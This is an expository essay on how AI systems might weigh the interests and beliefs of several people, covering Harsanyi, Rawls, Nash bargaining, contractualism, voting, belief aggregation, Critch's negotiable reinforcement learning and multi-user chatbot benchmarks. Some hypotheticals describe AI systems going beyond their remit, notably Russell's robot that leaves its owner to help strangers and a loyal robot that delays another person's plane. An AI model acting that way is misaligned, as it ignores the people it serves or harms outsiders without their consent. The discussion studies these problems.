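The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi had a second argument, which supports making them equal. Someone who had an equal chance of being any of the three people, and wanted the highest expected utility, would choose the option with the highest average utility. That option is X, which averages 6.3, compared with 5.5 for Z and 4.7 for Y.

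Amartya Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, questioned whether Harsanyi's theorem supports utilitarianism. Its utilities describe choices between gambles and need not measure how well off people are. Suppose everybody is cautious, so that a person's utility is the square root of their well-being. A utilitarian who cares about total well-being would prefer an option that gives two people well-being of 16 and 0 to one that gives them 9 and 4. But the utilities add up to 4 for the first option and 5 for the second, so Harsanyi's rule picks the second, more equal one.

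Harsanyi thought that the risks people accept to get something show how much they want it. One objection is that those risks also depend on how people feel about risk itself. This is less of a problem for an assistance game, which already defines utility by preferences. But people's attitudes to taking risks in their own lives would still affect how the system divides benefits between them, and it isn't clear why they should.

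### Fair chances and taking turns

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the assumption that the system itself should follow expected utility theory. Suppose plan B is unavailable, and the two housemates' assistant must choose between plan A, worth 0.6 to the first housemate and 0 to the second, and plan C, worth 0 to the first and 0.6 to the second. Both plans have a total utility of 0.6, and a coin toss between them has the same expected total. A utilitarian assistant therefore has no reason to toss the coin and could just pick A. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the second housemate a fair chance. But a system that maximises expected utility cannot strictly prefer a toss between two options it rates equally.

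A defender of the theorem can say that we described the outcomes too crudely, because missing out after a fair toss is better than never having had a chance, and the second housemate's utility should reflect that. The assistant would then have to learn how people feel about the way a plan is chosen as well as the plan itself, and this approach would not protect a housemate who was used to being overlooked and no longer minded.

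Another option is to apply a rule such as the product to people's expected utilities. The toss then scores 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and A and C score 0. But once the coin has selected A, the assistant is again choosing between A and C, and by the same calculation it should toss again. To avoid this, it has to remember the first toss and treat its result as final.

When a decision repeats, taking turns works better than tossing once. A single toss for the whole year would give the housemates equal chances but leave one of them with nothing for 365 evenings. If they alternate, each is certain to get 0.3 on average.

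Chatbots already answer with some randomness. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, suggest using this randomness for fairness, since a chatbot that always gives the same answer to a controversial question will always leave out some considerations on one side. Alternatively, the chatbot could pick a few answers that together represent people's views and list them in a single reply.

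People's claims may also differ in strength. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* starts from the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and argues for adding randomness to algorithmic decisions. If one hospital ward's claim on a delivery robot is twice as strong as another's, always serving the first ward gives the second nothing, while a weighted lottery would serve the second a third of the time. Such a lottery seems reasonable for routine deliveries but would be a bad way to decide who gets blood for a patient in surgery.

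### Priority for the worst-off

John Rawls thought that adding utilities ignores the fact that people are separate. In a move from Y to X, Person 3 loses three units and the others gain four each, but Person 3 gets none of that gain. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked which principles people would choose for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their position in it. Unlike Harsanyi's chooser, who has an equal chance of being anybody, Rawls's chooser has no probabilities and might end up in a position they couldn't tolerate. Rawls concluded that the chooser would judge each society by its worst position, which in the example means choosing Y.

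Harsanyi replied in 1975 that nobody sensible lives by this rule. Someone in New York with a dull, badly paid job would have to turn down a much better one in Chicago because the plane might crash on the way. Maximin also puts any gain for the worst-off person, however small, ahead of any gain for the others. It ranks an option worth 1.1 to each of the three people above option X, although the first two would lose nearly eight units each and the third would gain 0.1.

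Rawls did not intend his principle for every decision. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes his principles of justice, which require equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and also require that inequalities benefit the least advantaged. These principles govern the "basic structure" of society. Scholars disagree about whether that structure includes only institutions that can legally coerce people or also private companies with profound enough effects. Rawls also measured advantage mainly by things like income and opportunities, so his theory gives little support to a music assistant that always favours the housemate who is hardest to please.

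The case for protecting the worst-off is stronger when an AI system helps to run public institutions. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that norms of equal justice apply to such systems, and that their effects on the worst-off need particular attention.

Derek Parfit described a more moderate position, the priority view. Benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, but a large enough benefit to somebody better off can still outweigh a smaller one to somebody worse off. In the power family, any finite ρ below 1 gives this view. At ρ = 0, for instance, X beats the option worth 1.1 to everybody, with a product of 81 against 1.3. The priority view does not value equality for its own sake. Bringing the first two people down from 9 to 1 would make all three equal, but it would help nobody, so the priority view never counts it as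 an improvement.

Giving priority to the badly off causes a problem when choices involve risk. Suppose Person 1, on a matter that affects nobody else, must choose between a certain utility of 4.5 and a gamble with equal chances of 9 and 1. Person 1 prefers the gamble because its expected utility is 5. A system that applies ρ = 0 to the final outcomes values the gamble the same as a certain 3, because √(9 × 1) = 3, so it chooses the safe option. It overrules Person 1 about their own life to give priority to the badly off. The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve raised a similar objection in 2009. Applying the formula to expected utilities instead would let Person 1 gamble, but the system would then no longer follow expected utility theory, and the problem of the repeated coin toss would return.

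### Bargaining and the baseline

In 1950, John Nash asked what two rational people would agree on if each had something to fall back on. He proposed that the agreement should leave no joint gain unused, treat the two alike if their situations are symmetrical, stay the same if either person's utilities are rescaled, and stay the same if options they wouldn't have chosen are removed. Only maximizing the product of their gains over the fallback satisfies all four conditions.

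To see why, we can rescale both people's utilities so that the fallback is (0, 0) and the option with the largest product is (1, 1). If lotteries are available, the possible outcomes form a convex set, and all of them satisfy u₁ + u₂ ≤ 2. If one didn't, mixing a little of it with (1, 1) would give a larger product. Suppose the two people could choose any outcome that satisfies u₁ + u₂ ≤ 2. This problem is symmetrical, so they would agree on (1, 1). Removing the options that aren't actually available doesn't remove (1, 1), so they should still agree on it.

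Since it multiplies gains, the rule weighs proportional changes. Moving from X to Z cuts the first two people's utilities by 22% each and multiplies the third's by 2.5, which raises the product by about half. Many people find this a reasonable compromise between the other two rules. But it depends heavily on the fallback:

| Baselines for the three people | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 81 | 100 | **122.5** |
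| 4, 4, 0 | **25** | 4 | 22.5 |
| 0, 0, 2 | ruled out | **50** | 24.5 |

If the first two people could get 4 each without the assistant, the rule chooses X. If only Person 3 has a good alternative, worth 2, X would leave that person worse off than not using the assistant, so the rule chooses Y. The rule therefore gives more to people who need the assistant less. This is a plausible prediction of how bargaining ends, but Rawls objected that dividing things according to who can threaten whom is not justice.

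A designer could choose a different baseline, such as an equal division of the assistant's time or whatever each person is entitled to. But an equal division isn't always possible, and the designer would need a separate theory to decide what people are entitled to. If the baseline is instead what each person would actually have without the assistant, people have a reason to tamper with it. One housemate might hide the kitchen speaker, for example, so that the other has no music without the assistant. And if one member of the group can't gain anything from any option, the product of the gains is zero for every option. The system then has to leave that person out of the calculation, and the rule doesn't protect them from ending up below their baseline.

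### Rights and agreed norms

The system could guarantee everybody a minimum utility and then maximise the sum among the options that meet it, instead of putting everything into one score. With a minimum of 2, the system rules out X and picks Z. With a minimum of 3, it picks Y. No option meets a minimum of 4.5, so the designer also needs a rule for when the guarantee fails.

Rights can work in a similar way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that could produce copyrighted short stories. Most say yes, so adding up their enjoyment favours building it. The developer might still give copyright holders a veto, either because respecting people requires taking their ownership seriously or because everybody would support the veto once they understood its benefits and drawbacks. For judgements about harmful language, a developer could ask the people most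 affected by it, since they may also know more about it. In both cases, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn against confusing the rule inside the system with the ultimate standard of what is right. For example, a utilitarian could support the veto as a good practical way to promote welfare.

More broadly, they propose that systems follow norms that the affected people negotiate for each role, rather than maximise humanity's combined preferences. They argue that working out the combined optimum would take an impossible amount of information and computation, and that developers who must satisfy investors and a government have no incentive to build an impartially benevolent machine. They also think people will probably find it easier to agree on norms than on one scale that ranks all outcomes. If people can't agree, the system could follow norms they would have agreed to, or each party could run its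 own assistant, which works well as long as the assistants don't do much harm to outsiders.

The housemates could agree, for instance, to play no music after eleven. The assistant could then follow that norm every night without comparing their utilities. But one housemate would have preferred ten o'clock and the other midnight, and choosing between these raises the original question again. Norms reduce how often anyone has to weigh people's interests, but they don't remove the need. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) takes a similar view. It recommends low-effort approximations to what people would agree to under ideal conditions, because the ideal agreement can seldom be worked out. Its objective is mutual benefit, defined by preferences or welfare, "perhaps aggregated in some nonstandard way".

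Under the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, we should follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject. On one simple reading, we compare people's largest individual complaints. Person 3 could get 3 more than X gives, and Person 1 could get 4 more than Y gives. Under Z the largest complaint is only 2, so Z is the easiest to justify to each person. If a million people were in Person 1's position, the largest complaints would stay the same, but the sum would favour X even more strongly. Comparing individual complaints protects one person from a serious loss that brings everybody else a trivial gain. But it also gives no reason to help a thousand people instead of one when their complaints are equally serious.

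Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, propose that an AI system should follow principles that come out of a fair process. They criticise two common targets for AI: following people's intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and that neither adequately addresses the need to justify the system to the people affected, who may have very different beliefs about what is valuable. Under their proposal, ward staff, patients and visitors could all ask for the reasons behind the delivery robot's priorities and get an answer that didn't assume the hospital managers' values. The proposal wouldn't determine in advance whether those priorities should maximise the number of deliveries or protect the slowest ward.

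### Owners, guests and strangers

Applying any of these rules also requires deciding who is in the group. A smart speaker in a shared kitchen affects its owner, the owner's housemate, a dinner guest and the neighbour behind the wall. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that everyone a system affects should ideally have a say, with representatives for small children and animals, who can't easily be asked what they prefer.

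Counting everyone equally could lead a robot to neglect its owner. In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines a hungry owner who comes home from a hard day and asks the household robot for dinner. The robot answers that people in Somalia need its help more urgently, and leaves. Russell points out that nobody would buy such a robot, so nobody would build one and the people in Somalia wouldn't benefit either. He suggests that the robot will need some loyalty to its owner, perhaps related to what the owner paid, or that society could compensate owners for the loss of its services.

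Giving the owner a larger weight makes the robot more loyal, but no single weight works in every case. Suppose dinner is worth 1 to the owner, and the robot's help would be worth 50 to a stranger. To keep the robot at home, the owner's weight must be above 50. But with a weight of 60, the robot would also impose a loss of 50 on a stranger to get the owner a benefit of 1. Russell also describes this kind of harm, in an example where a robot loyal only to its owner resolves a clash in her diary by arranging for somebody else's plane to be delayed.

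It makes more sense to treat helping and harming differently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an ideal assistant that promotes its user's interests within limits and avoids harming or endangering anybody else. The robot may cook dinner for its user without helping strangers, but it may not delay their planes. This distinction needs a baseline, since harming somebody means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. If the robot has cleared snow from the pavement every winter and then stops, we could say that it harms passers-by or only that it no longer helps them, depending on the baseline.

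The size of the group matters more under some rules than others. Under maximin, a robot that counts everybody on Earth will never cook its owner dinner, because somebody else is always worse off. The same rule is not very demanding when it covers only two housemates. A designer who wants to give strong priority to the worst-off therefore has more reason to limit who is in the group or which decisions the rule covers.

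### What people choose in experiments

Rawls and Harsanyi made opposite predictions about what people would choose behind the veil. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested these predictions in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four to harvest trees. The other three members were bots, although in most of the studies participants believed they were people. Some positions in the group produced much larger harvests than others. Participants chose whether an AI assistant should help those who started with the greatest disadvantage or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those already doing well. Some chose before learning their own position, and others afterwards.

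The veil made people more likely to choose priority for the disadvantaged in four of the five studies. In the two largest, it multiplied the odds by 2.6 and 2.2. If 25% of people would choose priority when they know their position, odds 2.6 times higher would mean about 46% would choose it behind the veil. Priority choices made behind the veil were also more likely to last when researchers in the second study moved participants to new positions and asked them again. Among those who now had a selfish reason to switch away from priority, 66% of the veil group kept their choice, against 30% of the others. Among those with a selfish reason to abandon maximisation, 29% of the veil group and 33% of the others kept it.

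In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness explained 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk explained only 6.5%. This suggests that people don't favor giving priority to the worst-off only because they dislike risk, an explanation that would fit Harsanyi's account of utility quite well. The result is better evidence for Rawls's conclusion than for his reasoning, since he thought self-interested choosers would reach it without appealing to fairness.

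Two of the studies make the result harder to interpret. In one, the veil still increased support for priority even though participants knew that the others were bots and there was nobody to be fair to. In the other, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and found no reliable effect. That study had only 235 participants and may have missed a modest effect, but the wording of the descriptions may also explain part of the original result. Participants also could not choose a compromise, although in earlier experiments that Weidinger and colleagues cite, Frohlich and colleagues found support for mixed principles that guarantee a minimum and then maximise the average.

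In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues let a system design the rule. Four people played an investment game in which one started each round with 10 coins and the other three started with equal amounts, between 2 and 10 coins each. Each player chose how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a sharing rule paid it out. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate human players and their votes, then trained the system to find the sharing rule that would win the most votes. New groups of people tried this rule and a rival, and voted on which to play again.

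| Rival rule | How it shares the fund | Votes for the system's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | In proportion to the coins each person put in | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the share of their own coins each person put in | 54.5% |

Suppose the four start with 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins and put in everything. The fund grows to 25.6 coins. The libertarian rule pays the rich player 16 and the others 3.2 each, while both egalitarian rules pay everybody 6.4. Under the egalitarian rules, the rich player gets back less than they put in and may stop contributing, as happened under the liberal egalitarian rule. *Deep mechanism design* explains that neither extreme works when people start with unequal amounts, because libertarian sharing makes the inequality worse and loses the votes of the poorer majority, while equal sharing discourages the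 person with the most to give. The system's rule was close to the liberal egalitarian one, but paid almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins. At the most unequal starting point, it did not reliably beat the liberal egalitarian rule, winning 47.4% of the vote.

The functions in the power family couldn't express this rule directly, because they depend only on how much utility people end up with, not on what people contributed. If one housemate does all the cooking, many people would think this should affect whose music the assistant plays, even if both housemates' utilities stay the same.

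Winning votes is also a doubtful goal when the same people always lose. Koster and colleagues trained another version of the system with simulated players who cared only about their own returns. It paid most of the fund to the three poorer players, who had three of the four votes, but still lost to the first version, with 42.8% of the vote, because the rich player stopped contributing and this left everyone worse off. The rich player was safe only because they could withhold their coins, and a minority that depends on a system and has nothing to withhold would not have this protection.

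### Inferring the rule from past decisions

A designer could also try to learn the rule from someone who already makes such decisions. Pardeshi and colleagues give the example of health officials during the Covid-19 pandemic, who had to weigh medically vulnerable people against schoolchildren and parents. If we know how much each decision was worth to each person, we can look for the ρ and the weights that best explain the officials' choices. This is inverse reinforcement learning again, except that the demonstrator is a policy maker and we infer a welfare function instead of a reward.

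A single choice can narrow down ρ when the weights are known. An official who gives the three people in the first example equal weight and chooses Z must have a ρ between about −0.57 and 0.37. If the weights are unknown, an official who chooses Y may care about the worst-off, or may simply count Person 3 more than the others. Pardeshi and colleagues proved that the number of comparisons needed for d people grows only with log d if the weights are known, and roughly with d × log d if they aren't. Learning the weights of about 100 people is therefore feasible, but they warn that a whole country could require too much computation.

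Pardeshi and colleagues tested their algorithm on data from a charity that delivers donated food. An earlier project had learned utility functions for 18 of the people involved, including donors, volunteers and recipients, over hundreds of organisations that might receive a donation. Pardeshi and colleagues chose a ρ and a set of weights, used them to generate noisy judgements, and checked whether the algorithm could recover ρ and the weights from those judgements. Its estimates improved with more data and less noise. Estimates of ρ from comparisons were less stable when the true value was negative, probably because changing ρ then makes less difference to the choices.

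Since the judgements came from the formula, these tests don't show whether real officials follow any rule in the family. In one test the true value was 2.72, under which giving one person a utility of 3 and another almost nothing scores higher than giving them 2 each. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest that a learned rule could reveal an official's priorities and biases, or let a system imitate a successful official. The first use seems safer. If an official neglected people who never complained, the algorithm could report a low weight for them and the public could object, whereas a system that imitated the official would continue the neglect.

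### Who chooses the rule

Asking which rule leads to the best outcome doesn't help, because each rule's outcome is best by that rule's own standard. Adding utilities selects X, which has the largest sum, maximin selects Y, which has the highest minimum, and Nash welfare selects Z, which has the largest product.

People could vote on the rule, but they would need a rule for counting the votes. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, which we can take here to be the sum (S), maximin (M) and Nash welfare (N).

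| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | S, M, N |
| 4 | S, N, M |
| 9 | M, N, S |
| 4 | N, S, M |
| 2 | N, M, S |

With the same ballots, any of the three rules can win, depending on the voting method. The Borda rule selects Nash welfare. Instant runoff eliminates Nash welfare, which has the fewest first places, and then selects the sum over maximin by 12 to 11. The majority preferences form a cycle, and the ranked pairs method breaks it at the narrowest majority and selects maximin.

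In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) accepts that people will go on disagreeing about morality, and argues that the task is to find fair principles they can endorse anyway, rather than true ones. He considers three ways to do this, which are looking for an existing consensus, for instance on human rights, choosing behind a veil of ignorance, and combining people's views by voting. Each leaves something open. A consensus on human rights would forbid an assistant to spy on one housemate for the other, but it wouldn't determine whose music to play. The veil supports adding utilities if the chooser has an equal chance of being anybody, and maximin if the chooser has no probabilities and greatly fears the worst outcome. Voting still requires a choice of voting method.

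Choosing a rule therefore raises the problem of disagreement again, but the second disagreement may be smaller. People who disagree every evening may still agree that each should get a turn, and people who can't agree on a rule may accept the same procedure for choosing one. A procedure can also have authority for reasons unrelated to its mathematics. The housemates pay for the assistant and live with its decisions, so they can settle the rule between themselves and change it if it turns out badly. For public services, legislatures and courts can settle the rule, and people recognise their authority even when they lose.

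The users of a large chatbot have no such body. Conitzer and colleagues observe that developers have mostly used crowd-work platforms and contractors to recruit the people who give feedback. They suggest alternatives, such as using the methods that select citizens' assemblies, or letting people elect representatives or delegate their say to somebody they trust. Until developers do something like this, they choose the rule themselves, sometimes without realising it. Halpern and colleagues point out that every training objective that learns one reward from people who disagree already combines their preferences in a particular way, though no objective can settle which way is right.

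## What should the system do when people also disagree about the facts?

A nurse always takes a five-minute route from the pharmacy to her ward, although a shorter corridor takes two minutes. An assistant that plans routes for hospital staff could explain this in two ways. She may dislike the corridor so much that she would rather walk three extra minutes, or she may think it is probably closed. If she finds it closed, the trip takes eight minutes. If she thinks this will happen with probability p, she expects the corridor route to take 2 + 6p minutes on average, so she avoids it whenever p is above one half.

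Suppose an employee takes the long way around to avoid a corridor. The assistant should keep sending her that way if she dislikes the corridor, but if she wrongly thinks its door is closed, it should tell her that the corridor is open. The methods described so far usually assume that people know how their world works, so an assistant that knows the corridor is open would infer that she dislikes it. It would then weigh this supposed dislike against the preferences of colleagues who want to use the corridor. Avoiding a corridor that she thinks is probably closed is sensible, so the mistake would not come from any bias in her choices.

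The assistant could tell her the door is open and see whether she changes her route. A more general method is to offer people choices between prizes that depend on events. In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage proved that sufficiently rich and consistent choices of this kind determine both a person's probabilities and their utilities, apart from the unit and zero point of utility. His proof assumes that a prize is worth the same to the person whatever happens. Suppose someone is indifferent between £10 if it rains and £10 if it stays dry. If the money is worth the same to them either way, they think rain has a probability of one half, but if it is worth twice as much in the rain, because they would need a taxi, they think rain has a probability of one third. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, notes that without Savage's assumption about prizes, choices alone no longer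 determine beliefs.

### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that people agree about probabilities, and its conditions conflict when they don't. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, considered a group that forms its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values, and then maximises expected utility. They required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and never to choose one option when every member expects another to be better. They proved that the group must then take its beliefs from a single member.

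Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar result for groups whose preferences satisfy Savage's axioms. If the group must share every strict preference that all its members share, it has to copy either one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. If it must also share unanimous indifference, and prefer an option whenever some members prefer it and nobody objects, no rule meets all these requirements. Both results assume that people's beliefs and utilities differ enough.

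An example from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, shows where the conflict comes from. Two gentlemen are considering a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Suppose each is 85% sure that he will win. By his own beliefs, each expects

0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1

from the duel, so both prefer it to not fighting. But one of them will lose, so their utilities will add up to −4 whoever wins. A system that weights them equally should therefore oppose the duel, whatever it believes about their skill. To agree with them, it would have to give one man more than five times the other's weight and also be more than 83% sure that he would win.

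In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) used the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people agree on what to do but have incompatible reasons. He imagined a poor country deciding whether to build a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some of its people want their traditional way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to end it. The rest want to keep that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Everybody wants the bridge, but Mongin argued that an organisation offering to pay for it shouldn't treat this agreement as a reason to build, because it can't accept both sets of reasons.

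He thought the same could happen without uncertainty. Suppose everybody knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and also make poor people's lives easier. One group wants the first effect enough to accept the second, and the other group has the opposite preference. His objection seems weaker here, because each group knowingly gets something it values more than what it gives up. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No‐Betting‐Pareto Dominance*, treat the two cases differently because tastes can't be wrong, but when two people's beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be mistaken. They propose to count an agreement only if a single belief could justify it for everyone. The duel fails this test, since no single belief can make each man more than 83% likely to win. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, later argued that the test may be too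 narrow for people who don't have precise probabilities.

### Forming one belief for the group

Restricting unanimity in this way makes it possible to combine beliefs and utilities again. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler required the group to be indifferent between two options when all its members are, but only if the members agree on the probabilities of the options' outcomes. They proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its probabilities a weighted sum of its members' probabilities.

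A drawback of averaging probabilities is that the group's decision can depend on whether it averages before or after updating on new information. In Dietrich's version of the duel, one man gives a probability of 0.85 to being the stronger, 0.05 to his opponent being the stronger, and 0.10 to his opponent having a better weapon. The opponent gives these possibilities 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. They then learn that the weapons are equal. If the group averages their probabilities and then updates, it gives the first man an 83% chance of winning. If each man updates and the group then averages, it gives him 72%. With the utilities in Dietrich's example, the group favours a duel at 83% and opposes it at 72%.

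Dietrich's solution is to average geometrically, which means multiplying the two men's probabilities, taking the square root, and rescaling the results to add up to one. This gives 80% in either order, because Bayes' rule also works by multiplying. But if either person gives something a probability of zero, the group must too, no matter how confident the other is.

A system that knows how people formed their beliefs can sometimes do better than any average of those beliefs. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Each then says that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Each would say this only after drawing a white ball, since the other person's ball is probably black. An observer who hears both of them can conclude that both balls were white, so the total is even, although both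 people think it is probably odd.

### Moving weight to the better forecaster

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, instead kept people's beliefs separate and asked what policy they would agree on before the system starts work. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one person without being worse for another. Critch judged how good a policy is for each person by that person's own beliefs, and assumed that people know one another's beliefs and still disagree.

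If policies can include lotteries, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises

w₁ × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × E₂[U₂]

for some starting weights w₁ and w₂. Here E₁[U₁] is the first person's expected utility by that person's own beliefs, and E₂[U₂] is the second's. Now suppose the system will observe something, o, before it acts. Person i's expectation is an average over what the system might observe:

Eᵢ[Uᵢ] = sum over o of Pᵢ(o) × Eᵢ[Uᵢ given o].

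What the system does after one observation doesn't affect what happens after another, so it can choose its best response to each separately. After observing o, it should therefore maximise

w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁ given o] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂ given o].

The system multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what actually happened. Suppose the two housemates start with equal weights, and the first gives rain a probability of 0.9 while the second gives it 0.3. If it rains, the weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Dividing each by their total, 0.6, gives new weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

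| | First housemate | Second housemate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Weight if it rains | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Weight if it stays dry | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Weight each expects to have | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Each housemate expects to end up with more than half the weight, so both can like the arrangement. If they gave the same probabilities, the weights would never change, and the system would use the fixed weights of Harsanyi's theorem, as *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) also notes.

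The calculation has the same form as Bayes' rule, which *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) uses in its proof. The best policy is the one that would be best in an imaginary world where a random draw had made one person right about everything, including what is worth wanting. Each person's weight is the probability that they are the one who is right. The theorem holds even if nobody believes this story, but the story explains why someone who predicts the weather well also gains influence over unrelated choices, such as what music to play.

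In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 each would get from half. A robot that gives their preferences fixed, equal weights always cuts the cake in half, and Critch proved that any fixed weights leave at least one of them expecting less than 27.

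Desai and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated frozen lake laid out as a grid. One principal wanted the system to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move had a 20% chance of slipping. In a world without slipping, the system first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. Each success multiplied the first principal's weight, relative to the second's, by 1/0.8 = 1.25, so eight successes made it about six times as large. In a slippery world, the first move slipped. The first principal had given this a probability of zero, so their weight fell to zero and the system went to goal 2.

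The experiment also used 100 simulated runs from each point to estimate what the losing principal would expect from then on. In the world without slipping, the second principal continued to expect a good chance of reaching goal 2 until the system turned, probably because they still expected a slip, which would have settled the matter in their favour. The estimate then fell sharply. The experiment confirms that the algorithm behaves as the theorem requires, but it involved one small grid and no people.

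### Whether the loser should be held to the bet

Critch argues that without such bets, people would be turning down a policy that they all expect to be better. This matters most when they could refuse to share a system. If two countries can't agree on a shared AI system, each may build its own and race the other. Two people who can't agree on a household robot may buy one each. A policy that each person thinks is good, given their own beliefs, makes sharing more attractive even if they still disagree about the facts.

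But the cake agreement is a case of spurious unanimity. Alice prefers the bet only if she thinks red is more than two thirds likely, and Bob only if he thinks the same of green, so no single belief could make both of them prefer it. Whatever colour the cake looks, one person gets 30 and the other gets nothing, whereas sharing would give them 40 in total. If their utilities are on a common scale, the owners' disagreement about the robot's sensors leads it to reduce total utility by 10 for certain.

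The loser may also lose much more than one cake. Suppose the housemates stick to their forecasts of 0.9 and 0.3 every day for a month, and it rains on 18 days out of 30. The true frequency, 0.6, is halfway between their forecasts. Each rainy day multiplies the first housemate's relative weight by 3, but each dry day divides it by 7, so the second housemate ends up with 97% of the weight. People who learned from the weather would change their forecasts, and their weights would then move less. But if the first housemate stubbornly kept the same forecast, they would have almost no say over the kitchen speaker, even though they care about music as much as before.

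The loser may well refuse to accept this and switch the assistant off, which is the danger Desai and colleagues had in mind when they measured the loser's expectations. One of the paper's reviewers (NeurIPS, 2018) doubted that people would agree to such a policy, since they often prefer a fair outcome to an unfair Pareto-optimal one. A designer could keep everybody's weight above some minimum, but this would rule out some bets that everybody wanted to make.

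The method also needs to know what people believe, and they can sometimes gain slightly by exaggerating. If the first housemate claimed to be certain of rain instead of 90% sure, their expected weight would rise from 0.688 to 0.692. So the method doesn't fully remove the temptation to cheat, although another reviewer thought it did and liked that it rewards accurate forecasts. Critch lists honest reporting among the unsolved problems, along with learning people's beliefs and utilities. He also points out that if Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't, she should want to learn from it and not bet against him. So the theorem doesn't apply to the nurse until someone has told her about the door and she still disagrees.

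### Using the system's own beliefs

The main alternative is for the system to combine people's utilities with its own probabilities:

w₁ × E[U₁] + w₂ × E[U₂],

where both expectations now use the system's beliefs and the weights stay fixed. Mongin calls the economists who favour this the "ex post" school, because they respect unanimity about outcomes but not about uncertain prospects. With equal weights, such a system would stop the duel and cut the cake in half. Being wrong about the weather would cost nobody their say, and people's opinions could still serve as evidence, as in the urn example.

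Alice could object that the robot gave her an option she expects to be worth 20 instead of one she expects to be worth 27. Bob could make the same objection, and they could ask whom the robot is serving if it overrules them both. This objection is strongest when the only people who bear the risk are those who understand it. If Alice and Bob explicitly bet on the cake, the robot could honour the bet as it would any other agreement between them, without assuming that they would also have agreed to bet their future influence.

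Someone whose beliefs differ from the system's can also object that the system may be wrong. Mongin notes that the ex post school doesn't say how the system should form its beliefs. This hardly matters for a corridor door, because anyone can go and look. It matters more when the housemates disagree about whether a diet is healthy, or when two countries disagree about whether a treaty will hold, because whoever trains the system would then have a large influence on the result.

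It also isn't always possible to separate a person's utilities from their beliefs. Suppose the first housemate values a concert at 0.6, mainly because they expect a particular singer to appear, and the assistant knows that the singer has cancelled. The assistant shouldn't use 0.6, but to find the right number it has to know which beliefs the 0.6 depends on. Mongin reports this as a general criticism of the ex post school, because what we call an outcome usually involves further uncertainty, and people's utilities for the outcome already include their beliefs about that uncertainty.

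## How well do present systems serve several people at once?

Most current assistants have no separate label for a second user. A chatbot receives a conversation as a series of labelled messages, usually with one label for the developer's instructions, one for the user and one for the assistant's replies. If both housemates write to it, the software has to put their messages under the same "user" label and add their names to the text. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how training also assumes a single user. Developers first train the model to imitate one good reply to each conversation, and then to earn a high score from one reward function. Neither step separates one person's aims from another's or marks which information each person may see.

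### Following a ready-made rule

A model can still read the names and try to treat people separately. To measure how well models do this, Yang and colleagues built Muses-Bench, which tests 26 language models on three office tasks with simulated colleagues. They define the general problem as choosing, from the actions a policy allows, the one that maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities, where the weights reflect each person's priority.

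In the first task, the model gets instructions from people whose authority ranges from 1 to 10. A chief executive may want to announce that work on a new product is stopping, while an engineer wants to continue it and post updates on a personal blog. The model has to list the instructions it accepts and then carry them out. Its score for choosing is

2 × (valid instructions accepted) / (all instructions accepted + all valid instructions),

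so a model that accepts two of four valid instructions and one invalid one scores 4/7, or 57%. A second score records whether the reply meets simple requirements, such as a word limit.

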